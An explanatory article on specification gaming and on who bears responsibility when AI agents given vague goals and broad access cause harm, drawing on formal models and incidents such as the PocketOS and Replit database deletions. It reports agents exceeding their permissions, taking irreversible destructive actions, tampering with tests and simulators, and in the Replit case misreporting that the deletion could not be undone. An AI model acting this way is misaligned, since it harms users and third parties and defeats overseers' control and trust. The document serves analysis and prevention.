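# Specification gaming and responsibility for harm from vague goals and broad permissions

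## Goals, permissions and the parties who can be held responsible

Specification gaming is behaviour by an AI system that satisfies its objective as written but defeats the intended purpose. In the best-known example, from 2016, the AI company OpenAI was training programs to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. It used reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries out actions and shifts towards those that earn a higher score. Most people would say that the aim of the game is to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for completing the course. The researchers assumed that a program with a high score would also race well.

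OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play a boat-racing game. The agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, timing each pass to knock over the same three targets as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, hit other boats, went the wrong way and never finished the race, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

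The boat's score was a proxy, a measurable stand-in that designers tell a system to maximise in place of what they really want. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote OpenAI's account, argued that exact goals are often impossible to write down, so designers use "imperfect but easily measured proxies", which often work well. Reward hacking is a narrower term for specification gaming of a training reward or a test score, and the circling boat is an example of both.

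*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) gives a second example, in which an agent had to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block upside down, which raised that face without stacking anything. To rule this out, the designers would have had to add that the red block's top face must be above its bottom face, and that its bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block. Both conditions are obvious once somebody has seen the flipped block. An objective that lacks them is under-specified, meaning that it leaves out things its author cares about, so useless or harmful ways of reaching it still count as success.

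Whether an odd solution counts as gaming depends on what the person who set the goal intended. Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block on the same spectrum as Move 37, which startled human experts and helped the Go program AlphaGo win a match, and they concede that no objective test separates the two kinds of surprise. This matters once a solution causes damage, because the person who set the goal will say they never meant the harmful route, and often the only record of what they meant is the vague instruction itself.

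People now state goals to machines mainly by typing ordinary sentences, rather than through training rewards. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance that six cyber security agencies from five countries wrote together, gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime. The agent might switch off security updates because they force reboots, which would be specification gaming even though no training reward or test score was involved.

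### What an agent can do and what it may do

The boat could not affect anything outside its game. A current AI agent is usually a language model that somebody has connected to software tools so that it can carry out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. Its permissions are the actions it is able and allowed to take. It may read, change or delete files, spend money, send messages in its user's name, or reach other computers over a network. It may also hold credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to an account).

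Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, describe a case in which permission to send email lets a vague instruction cause harm. A lawyer asks an AI assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback but doesn't say that it should go only to the in-house team. The assistant sends the brief more widely, and confidential material leaves the firm. If the assistant had been unable to send email, the same misreading would have produced at worst a bad draft.

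Computer scientists have long distinguished between what a system is able to do and what it is allowed to do. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defined access as the ability to make use of information in a computer, and authorising as granting somebody that access. A permission was a particular form of allowed access, such as permission to read a file as opposed to permission to write to it. Ideally, a system would be able to do only what some person had decided to allow. In practice it can do more, because access settings are coarser than people's intentions.

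The six agencies illustrate the gap with an imaginary update agent. A company wants the agent to install security patches and gives it write access to the whole file system. A malicious employee from outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs. Its access settings permitted the deletion, but nobody with the authority to order it had done so.

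A similar real incident, without the malice, occurred in August 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), citing a report by ABC News, described an AI assistant whose user wanted places in gym classes. The assistant changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules permitted, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. Although the assistant was able to remove the customer, it was not authorised to do so in any ordinary sense.

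Saltzer and Schroeder used "principal" for the entity that receives authorisations in a computer system, and therefore called it the "unit of accountability". Many people now give an agent their own login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by two staff members at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this as a common pattern that opens gaps in accountability, since the agent can then impersonate its user. The system records the user as the principal, whether the user or the agent deleted something.

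Least privilege is the standard rule for keeping what programs and users can do close to what they are authorised to do. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", mainly because this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that investigators have fewer programs to examine when somebody has misused a privilege, which bears directly on responsibility. Their paper describes an airline where a reservation clerk can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, and a boarding clerk can also print the full passenger list for a flight. The airline may withhold the list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

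The rule of least privilege is easiest to follow when somebody knows in advance what the job needs, as with a payroll program. It is harder to follow for an agent that chooses its own steps. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the standards body (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose "required actions might not be fully predictable" at deployment. Even without an answer, some permissions are clearly too broad. The six agencies mention a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

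### Developer, deployer, operator and third party

Suppose a mail-order company buys a coding agent. The developer (some authors say "designer") is the AI company that designed and trained the underlying model. The deployer puts the system into service for a purpose and connects it to tools and data. Here the deployer is the mail-order company, whose IT department has linked the agent to the company's code and customer database. A programmer at the company tells the agent to clear out the old test records and gives it the database password. The programmer is the operator, the person or team that sets the goal and grants the access for a particular run. The agent deletes several hundred live orders along with the test records, and customers who have paid receive nothing. Those customers are third parties because they did not build, deploy or instruct the system. If the agent had destroyed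 only the company's own code, the company would have suffered a loss but no third party would have been harmed.

In practice, there is often a vendor between the developer and the deployer, such as a company that builds a coding tool on a model another company trained. The vendor may make some of the decisions about tools and access that the IT department makes in the mail-order example. The six agencies address their advice to "developers, vendors and operators", where "operators" covers both the deployer and the operator in that example.

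One organization can also hold all three roles. In the boat race, OpenAI trained the agent, put it into the game and chose the score as its goal. Any AI company that runs its own model on its own machines for its own work is in the same position, and it has no customer who could share or take the blame. A private person who sends an assistant to book a gym class is both deployer and operator, though they usually haven't thought about being either.

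### Who caused the harm, who deserves blame, who must pay

When people ask who is responsible for the lost orders, they may be asking who caused the loss, who deserves blame for it, or who must pay for it. These questions often have different answers, so people who treat them as one question often seem to disagree when they don't.

Causing a harm requires only a causal link, and the mail-order case has several. The orders would have survived if any one of three things had been missing: the programmer's instruction, the password, or the model's tendency to delete records without checking what they are. Asking who caused a harm therefore tends to produce a list of parties, and the list can be hard to compile. The six agencies describe a faulty payment that has passed through separate planning, retrieval and execution agents, each with a narrow task and its own fragment of the logs, so that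 nobody can easily find the component or design choice at fault. Repeating the run may not identify the fault, since an agent can act differently on identical prompts.

Causing harm is not enough to make someone blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of young children, who can cause damage without being morally responsible for it. Philosophers usually hold that people deserve blame only if they had enough control over the action and knew enough about it.

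Responsibility in cases about AI depends mostly on the knowledge condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates this condition with an example. John presses a wall button that he takes for a light switch, but it starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. John caused the injury, but his mistake seems to excuse him. If he had thrown away the operating booklet unread, or failed to read a conspicuous warning sign above the button, his ignorance may be his own fault, and most philosophers hold that culpable ignorance excuses only partly or not at all. A programmer who hands over a database password without finding out what it gives access to seems much like John in the case where he fails to read the sign.

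Philosophers also disagree about how precise the foresight must be. Some require a belief that the kind of event that occurred might follow, while others require only a belief that somebody might be harmed. An operator who knew that coding agents sometimes break things but never thought about customers' orders has an excuse under the stricter view, but probably not under the looser one.

How much people blame one party for a harm depends partly on which other parties are involved. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants rated how much an AI system and its human user had each contributed to a harm. Adding a developer to the story lowered ratings of the user but hardly changed ratings of the AI system. Participants rated the developer about the same whether it had ignored its safety evaluations for profit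 or had never run any.

Whether a party has to pay for harm depends on a legal rule, and three kinds of rule come up repeatedly. Under negligence, a party is liable for harm that it caused by failing to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it is liable however much care it took. Under vicarious liability, one party is liable for the wrongs of another who acts on its behalf, as an employer is for an employee. If the programmer was careless with the password, the mail-order company may have to compensate its customers even though its managers did nothing wrong. If developers were strictly liable, the AI company would have to pay even if its testing had been exemplary. So a party can owe money without deserving blame, and a reckless party can deserve blame but owe nothing.

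None of these rules makes the software itself liable. *Operational Agency* (2026), a legal proposal for tracing fault through AI systems, represents each incident as a graph of causal links between people, companies and AI agents. The agents appear as causes but cannot be liable, because they lack legal personality. A court would use the agents' characteristics to judge the choices of the humans who designed and deployed them. Air Canada has already been held responsible for its chatbot's mistake. In 2022 the chatbot mistakenly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare, and a tribunal ruled in February 2024 that the promise bound the airline, as Gabriel and colleagues report.

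### The positions on responsibility

Much of the disagreement about an incident depends on whether somebody could have foreseen the harm and whether a clearer goal or narrower access would have prevented it. People who judge those facts differently, or who are answering different questions among the three, hold different parties responsible.

One position is that the developer should be held responsible, because it designed and trained the model that behaved harmfully. Another is that the deployer or operator should be, because they chose to use the system, set its goal and granted its permissions. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) draws on both positions. It makes the agent, as a stand-in for its designer's intent, responsible for protecting the user and resolving any problems involving third parties, but leaves the end user with final responsibility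 for choosing to use the service.

A third group would divide responsibility by role, and *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026) even gives every party a number between 0 and 1 for each harmful event and each dimension of responsibility. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether the agent's owner, the user who triggered the behaviour or the deploying organisation is responsible.

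The remaining position is that sometimes nobody can fairly be blamed, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) illustrates the worry with a car. The manufacturer may be at fault if it fitted the brakes badly, and the driver is responsible if the car worked as specified, but an autonomous AI system may have nobody in the driver's position.

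## How a vague goal and wide access combine to cause harm

An agent with an incomplete goal can do damage by taking resources away from things the goal leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically and proves when the damage is certain. The model doesn't include permissions, but they can be added with a little arithmetic. The extended model shows why the same vague instruction can do almost no harm in one deployment and a great deal in another.

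### The Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model

A person cares about L attributes of the world and wants more of each. The person cannot change the world directly and acts through a robot, which stands for any AI agent. Nobody can list everything that matters, so the robot's objective includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The attributes depend on limited resources, so once those are fully used, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The robot starts from the present state of the world and increases its objective as far as the resources allow.

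Their first theorem is that if the robot settles in some final state, every attribute missing from its objective has fallen to its floor. Suppose a missing attribute were still above its floor. The robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled. The argument doesn't require the robot to be hostile, or even to have any information about the missing attribute.

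Hitting the floor may be harmless. If the missing attribute is the layout of a report, the worst outcome is an ugly report. The second theorem gives conditions under which the person's losses can exceed any limit. One is that some missing attribute has a floor so low that the outcome becomes terrible before the attribute stops falling. The other is that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, so no attribute can grow forever and make up for the rest. When both conditions hold, the person loses no matter which J attributes they mentioned or which method the robot uses.

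The second condition usually holds because of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value the person gains from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. The condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows, provided that total value and total resource use are each the sum of the individual attributes' contributions, and that the resources needed to raise an attribute further never become negligible.

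Their own example is a website that ranks content for its users. The designer cares equally about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The best ranking sets each at 5, for a total of 20. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the objective contains only revenue and engagement quality. As the system optimises them, the total rises at first, levels off and then falls. If those two end at about 7.1 and the others at zero, the total is about 14. The total eventually drops below its starting value whichever pair is measured.

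*Consequences of Misaligned AI* appeared at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. One reviewer summarized its theorem roughly as saying that an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if it can reach an arbitrarily bad region. The meta-review also recorded a doubt about how far the results apply to current real-world settings. Both comments are fair. Someone deploying a calendar assistant learns little from a theorem about unlimited losses, and needs to know what this assistant could take away from, and how much.

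The rise and fall has some experimental support. In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised an agent more and more strongly against a learned stand-in for human judgement. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that the agent's score from the stand-in kept rising while its true performance peaked and then declined. The experiment measured "true" performance with a fixed model instead of human raters, so the finding extends to real human preferences only by inference.

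### Ten units shared between speed and data safety

The following example, which is not from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, illustrates permissions. It uses the incomplete objective and limited resources from their model and adds a cap on how much the agent may move.

A company has ten units of capacity to divide between speed (a) and data safety (b). The true value of a division is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The company starts with the best division, (5, 5), which is worth 4.47. The operator's objective includes only a, so the agent shifts as many units from safety to speed as its permissions allow.

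| Units the agent may move | Speed, data safety | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5, 5 | 4.47 | 0 |
| 1 | 6, 4 | 4.45 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 7, 3 | 4.38 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 8, 2 | 4.24 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 9, 1 | 4.00 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 10, 0 | 3.16 | 1.31 |

The goal is the same in every row. The company loses 0.09 when the agent is allowed to move two units and 1.31, about fourteen times as much, when it is allowed to move everything. Moving the last unit causes a larger loss than moving the first four combined, because it removes the only data safety the company has left.

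Pursuing an incomplete goal can also help at first. Suppose the company had started at (2, 8), with too much capacity in safety and a value of 4.24. An agent allowed to move three units would bring it to (5, 5) and raise the value to 4.47. An agent allowed to move six would bring it to (8, 2) and return the value to 4.24, and one allowed to move all eight would lower it to 3.16. A good result from a trial with narrow access would therefore not show the operator what happens when the agent can move eight units.

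In this example the damage stops at 3.16, because data safety cannot fall below zero. The published theorem about unlimited losses applies only when attributes can fall much further. If a company loses its only copy of its customers' orders, the harm may be closer to what the theorem describes than to the limited damage in the table.

### What limits the loss

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up make the agent's work benefit the person. The first requires the agent to leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. If the objective values the named attributes as the person does, any rise in the agent's score is then a real improvement. In the ten-unit example, the agent would have nothing to do when speed and data safety are both at 5. If the company bought two more units of capacity, though, the agent could raise speed to 7 without touching data safety, and the value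 would rise to 4.88.

The robot has to leave many attributes of its environment alone, which is difficult because nobody has listed them. Permissions can solve part of this problem. An agent without write access to the backups cannot damage them, even if the goal doesn't mention them.

The other change is to let the person regularly replace the objective or switch the robot off. This fails if the robot will wreck an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain elsewhere, because the only safe choice then is to switch it off at once. It works if the robot is efficient, meaning it lowers unmentioned attributes only as far as its objective requires. The person then names the J attributes that currently have the highest sensitivity, and near the current state every gain in score is a real gain. From (2, 8) the right attribute to name is speed, and from (8, 2) it is data safety. The robot must change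 the world slowly enough for the person to issue a new objective before it has gone too far, and it must leave the person able to do so. If the two changes are combined, so that the person repeatedly names the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot leaves the others alone, the process converges on the best possible state.

For an agent that can move all ten units in one unattended run, however, there is no second objective.

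Writing a complete goal at the start may be impractical for an operator. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) proved a lower bound on how much information about a designer's preferences a safe objective must contain, if the agent is capable enough to maximise it fully and the objective judges only outcomes. The bound grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the objective must identify. It must identify many because any particular one may turn out to be unattainable. For a coding agent, they suggest that one outcome, a full record of future prompts, data and logs, might take terabytes to describe, and that the objective might have to identify millions or billions of outcomes.

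Those figures are rough guesses, and the theorem assumes that the agent can learn nothing about other outcomes from knowing how good one is. Human preferences are much more regular. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of outcomes that people value equally, but they keep the number large only by assuming that similar outcomes are about equally attainable. It is safer to accept their more modest point that a designer can patch any particular failure after seeing it but cannot list every failure beforehand.

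They also prove a counterpart to the table, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Under a mild condition, however little information the objective contains, the agent can improve on the starting point with the right objective and the right limit on its optimisation. The limit in their theorem keeps the agent's behaviour close to a harmless baseline, while a permission restricts what the agent can access. Either restriction can stop the agent before the gains turn into losses.

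### When an incomplete goal is harmless

Every instruction leaves things out, and most do no harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026), an analysis of the ways AI systems might fail, describes what else has to go wrong for harm to occur. It gives each course of action open to an agent, or policy, one score on the specified goal and another on what people actually want. The two scores can differ for every policy without causing trouble. If one is always double the other, for instance, both rank the policies identically.

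A goal is defective when at least one policy that maximises the specified score is unacceptable to the people concerned. Even then, permissions or another safeguard may stop the agent from choosing that policy or carrying it out. An incomplete goal is therefore dangerous only if optimising it leads the agent to an unacceptable policy that its permissions allow. If the company in the ten-unit example accepts any value of 4 or more, the goal is equally incomplete in all six rows of the table, but the result is unacceptable in only one.

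Sienicki and Sienicki also prove that extra options that carry no penalty never lower the best score an agent can reach on its objective. In the table, raising the limit from two units to five increases the best reachable speed from 7 to 10, while the true value drops from 4.38 to 3.16. An operator who watches only the score will see every extension of access as an improvement.

They also show that if the specified score is within some small amount ε of the true score for every available policy, then maximising the specified score gives a true score at most 2ε below the best available. This guarantee requires the bound to hold for every policy, but operators check a goal against the cases they can think of, and a capable optimiser may settle on a case that nobody thought of. Wider access adds more policies that somebody would have to check.

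### Why more tools leave more out

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, give a reason to think that wide access also makes the goal less complete. They count the separate ways a piece of work can be good or bad. Each tool adds at least one, which is whether the agent uses it correctly. Each pair of interacting tools adds at least one more, such as whether one tool's output is a suitable input for the other. For example, an agent that can only read the customer database may be safe, and so may an agent that can only send email, but an agent that can do both can email the database to a stranger.

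If every pair of tools interacts, each tool and each pair must work correctly. That makes at least 15 things to get right with 5 tools, 210 with 20 and 1,275 with 50. If the operator's goal and checks cover one thing per tool, the share covered is a third with 5 tools, under a tenth with 20 and about 4 percent with 50. Wang and Huang prove that this share tends to zero unless the resources for evaluation grow at least as fast as the square of the number of tools.

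The count depends on how finely one divides up quality, as they acknowledge. Their result is also about neglect, since the agent puts too little effort into whatever nobody checks, and this often makes the work poor rather than harmful. They propose a good test, which is to give the same model larger and larger sets of tools and measure the quality of what goes unchecked, but they leave it to future work.

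Wang and Huang's model improves on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's in one respect. The robot in the earlier model gives no weight to attributes missing from its score, whereas Wang and Huang allow for an agent that has partly absorbed its owner's real aims. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the score, rather than those aims, drives the agent's behaviour. In the ten-unit example, with the same square roots, an agent with λ = 0.5 settles at (8, 2), worth 4.24, and stops there even if it is allowed to move all ten units. At λ = 0.9 it settles at about (9.9, 0.1), worth 3.46. The loss therefore depends on the goal and the access, which the operator and deployer control, and on λ, which the developer's training largely determines.

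### Classes of failure

Several different failures fit this general account, and they call for different precautions.

The agent that flipped the Lego block exploited a loophole in the measure. A measure and the intended result usually go together, but the agent finds a situation in which it can satisfy the measure without producing the result. Krakovna and colleagues collected around 60 examples of specification gaming from existing lists and other researchers' contributions. In one, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk exploited a bug in the simulator by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground. In another, human evaluators judged whether a robot hand had grasped an object, and the hand learned to hover between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes language-model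 agents that call a search tool because the procedure requires it and then guess the answer without using the results.

An agent that exploits a loophole typically leaves the task undone, as in the boat race, but one that breaks an unstated constraint may do the task very well. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, imagine a company that tells a customer-retention agent to reduce churn, the rate at which customers cancel. The agent discovers that guilt-laden messages reduce cancellations, and it escalates until it is harassing people. Churn does fall. The company did not tell the agent not to badger customers, presumably because no human employee would have needed telling. Customers' peace of mind is a missing attribute in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's sense, and the agent reduces it to raise retention, the attribute the goal includes.

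Agents sometimes use their access for something other than its intended purpose. The gym assistant did this when it removed another customer from the waiting list. Similarly, a coding agent at the software company PocketOS deleted company data with a credential created for other work. This can happen because a password or token works for every action it technically allows, and its intended purpose is seldom recorded in a form that software can enforce. The goal may be clear in such cases, but there is no limit on how the agent pursues it. Narrower access could supply that limit without rewording the goal.

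Agents may also take increasingly drastic steps when they cannot do a task. Suppose the mail-order company's programmer asks its agent to fetch yesterday's orders from a supplier's server, but the supplier has switched the server off, so no legitimate step will succeed. If the goal gives no credit for reporting failure, any action with even a small chance of success ranks above stopping. The agent might try a colleague's password or copy the orders from a system it should not enter. Each failed attempt rules out a milder option and leaves the drastic ones. OpenAI has included impossible tasks in its tests, so the situation is not just hypothetical. Giving credit for an honest report of failure would remove some of the incentive, and narrow access would leave fewer drastic options.

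An agent can tamper with a measure only if it can reach whatever does the measuring. Krakovna and colleagues point out that every specification exists physically, as a file on a computer or as preferences in a person's head, and an agent acting in the real world may be able to alter it. Marklund and colleagues imagine an electricity company whose coding agent maintains the software for a power grid. The agent's objective combines the number of outages with the results of simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold, so the agent loosens the thresholds, which breaks an unstated constraint. The software would now fail its simulation tests, so the agent tampers with the measure by rewriting the simulator. Together, the two changes hide a growing risk of blackout from the people who rely on the tests.

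Keeping the simulator out of the agent's reach would prevent that particular move, but it is harder to keep an agent away from everything that affects its score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tests agents that can read files, run commands and write output for an automatic grader. Its designers expect an agent to come across a parser, a metadata file or a scoring script just by exploring its workspace during an ordinary task. Wang and Huang add that a very capable agent might not need access to the grader, because it might produce work too complex for its evaluators to assess accurately. They conjecture that beyond some level of capability agents would deliberately put effort into this, but they have only a partial argument for it.

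### Failures with other causes

Specification gaming is only one way an agent can go wrong. A useful test is whether the harmful action did better on the stated goal than the harmless alternatives. If it did, the goal was defective; otherwise, something else caused the harm.

An honest mistake fails the test because the agent would have done better on its own goal by avoiding it. Chocron and colleagues describe a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that sends millions of queries an hour to another company's service, slowing it down for other users. Monitoring prices doesn't require that many queries. A more capable agent would make fewer such mistakes, but greater capability can make gaming worse. Krakovna and colleagues observe that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would miss.

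In outside manipulation, someone other than the operator supplies the harmful goal. For example, a browsing agent reads a web page where an attacker has planted an instruction, and it begins sending private data to the attacker. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The operator's own goal may have been sensible, but the permissions the operator granted still determine how much data the agent can send.

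An agent can also learn the wrong goal in training even when the feedback is correct. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) calls this goal misgeneralisation and distinguishes it from reward hacking and from tampering with the reward. Suppose a developer correctly rewards a clean-up agent for deleting test records, but every old record in the training databases happens to be a test record. The agent may learn to delete old records instead. An operator who later writes a careful instruction about test records could still lose old live orders, because the agent learned the wrong goal before the operator was involved.

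Investigators may not be able to tell from the damage alone which of these happened. When the mail-order company's agent deleted several hundred live orders, it may have mistaken them for test records. It may have learned in training that old records are disposable. Or the instruction to clear out old test records may have come with a score for the space it freed, in which case deleting the orders was gaming. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against automatically attributing an observed failure to the objective, because a trained system does not necessarily maximise the criterion its developers trained it on. Investigators have to trace the failure to the specification, the learning, the execution or some combination. The cause matters for responsibility because the operator wrote the instruction and the developer did the training.

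### The taxonomy in *Who Owns This Agent?*

Chocron and colleagues use a different classification. They aim to trace a harmful agent to the account that runs it, so they begin with the operator's intentions. If the operator means harm, they classify by target: computer systems, individuals, groups of people, shared resources such as open knowledge projects, and other AI systems. Otherwise, they classify by the source of the failure.

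Agent-side failures include misreading a goal, overreaching, optimising a proxy too hard and adopting harmful intermediate objectives. Operator-side failures include technical faults such as endless retries, overly broad mandates such as "resolve all complaints", and actions outside the agent's scope. Environment-side failures occur when outside content redirects the agent, as in prompt injection.

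Most of the classes above fit this scheme. Loopholes and broken constraints fall mainly on the agent's side, access used beyond its purpose on the operator's side, and outside manipulation on the environment's. Escalation could count as overreaching or as a harmful intermediate objective. The scheme has no headings for tampering with the measure or for goals wrongly learned in training, and it has no developer's side. That is reasonable for a scheme meant to find the responsible account, since the account belongs to the operator, but it is less helpful for judging whether the developer could have trained the agent differently.

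The scheme also has trouble with cases that combine a vague goal and a harmful strategy. Chocron and colleagues classify the churn incident as agent-side because the agent over-optimised its goal. Yet "reduce churn" is the same sort of instruction as "resolve all complaints", which they classify as operator-side because the mandate was overbroad. Either incident could go under either heading, because the operator gave a target without limits and the agent pursued it in a way that a decent employee would not have. Chocron and colleagues say that their distinction concerns the operator's intent and does not settle whether the operator ultimately bears responsibility, so classifying an incident as agent-side does not show that the operator was blameless.

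## Deployed agents that did damage with access they had been given

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental firms to manage bookings and payments. Judging who is responsible for such an incident requires knowing what the operator asked for, what access the agent had, what it did, how much damage followed and whom the parties blamed. The PocketOS incident is unusually well documented because both PocketOS and the company that stored its data published their accounts of it.

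### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday, April 24, a coding agent was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system where programmers test changes before customers see them. The agent was Cursor, a commercial coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, is the fullest account. Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and PocketOS had put explicit safety rules in the project's configuration.

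The agent could read files and run commands. One of the files held a token for Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it allowed any action in the account, including deleting live data.

During the task the agent met a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a Railway volume, a unit of storage. It looked for a token, found the one for web domains in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a single deletion request. Railway's system did not ask for confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production database that PocketOS's customers were using, along with its backups.

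When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. Crane calls this reply a confession. It is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) does support the agent's explanation, reporting that the volume had the same name in staging and production.

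The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no accounts in the restored database, but the payment system was still billing them. The firms and their customers, who were third parties, bore much of the immediate harm.

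Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes an April 27 post in which Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. The damage was therefore a weekend of disruption and emergency work, rather than the loss of three months of records that Crane first described.

### What each company contributed

PocketOS was both deployer and operator. It kept a powerful token where the agent could read it, and it had no recent backup beyond the agent's reach. Crane says the company didn't know what the token could do and would never have stored it if it had known. He also complains that Railway kept the backups in the same volume as the data. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, but Crane says the warning was buried.

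Crane's ignorance about the token is easier to excuse than his ignorance about the backups, because Railway accepts that its process for creating tokens didn't make the choice of access obvious. There was a warning about the backups, so in that respect he is closer to the man who threw away the treadmill's operating booklet unread. Many onlookers were less forgiving of both. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (roughly, "It's entirely this guy's fault"), reported that Crane blamed his suppliers while internet commenters blamed him.

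Cursor connected the model to files and commands, and its documentation advertised guardrails that could stop actions destructive to production systems, but nothing stopped this one. Crane argues that a rule in a system prompt (a vendor's standing instructions to a model) is only advice, and that the software that accepts the agent's requests has to enforce the limits. He also cites an earlier failure in which an agent deleted files despite an explicit order to halt. In December 2025, a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in the mode meant to restrict that agent. Tom's Hardware had found no statement from Cursor about PocketOS by the time the data was recovered.

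Railway did publish an account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which confirms the most damaging part of Crane's story. A customer who deleted a volume by clicking in Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request directly, Railway deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests. It had kept separate disaster backups off site, and it says the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable.

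The two companies disagree about the token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, for a single workspace or for a single project and environment, and says PocketOS's token had the broadest scope available. Both may be partly right. Railway's narrower tokens restrict where a program can act, whereas Crane wanted a token restricted to one kind of action, such as managing domains. A token limited to staging should have protected the production database, but if PocketOS needed a token to manage the production site's domains, even the narrowest one Railway offered might not have.

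Anthropic trained the model, which responded to a minor obstacle with an irreversible step that nobody had asked for. Crane stresses that he was paying for the flagship model, so no vendor could tell him he should have used a better one. But he attributes the incident to failures by Cursor and Railway and in the backup design, and leaves the model's share of responsibility for a later piece. Railway didn't emphasize the model's responsibility either. Abdelwahab says the agent treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem, but adds that this is not a criticism of agents or of the people who build with them. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Anthropic. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Crane as a deployer and Anthropic as the developer.

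Aquino quotes Francesca Rossi, who leads IBM's work on responsible AI, as saying that only people can be accountable for what an AI system produces. Her view rules out blaming the agent, but the people who contributed to this deletion worked at four companies.

### Replit, Amazon and a hobbyist's website

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything without his permission. It still had write access to the live database, and it deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. It then falsely told Lemkin that the deletion could not be reversed. He restored the data himself.

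Lemkin blamed Replit in a series of public posts, and Replit largely agreed. Its chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, said it should never have been possible, and announced that Replit would separate development databases from live ones. Unlike Crane, Lemkin had clearly told the agent not to make any changes, but nothing in the software enforced his instruction.

In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system in December 2025. The agent reportedly deleted and recreated the environment it was working in, and a 13-hour interruption followed. Amazon said the interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region. It blamed user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and said that any developer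 tool or a manual action could have caused the same problem.

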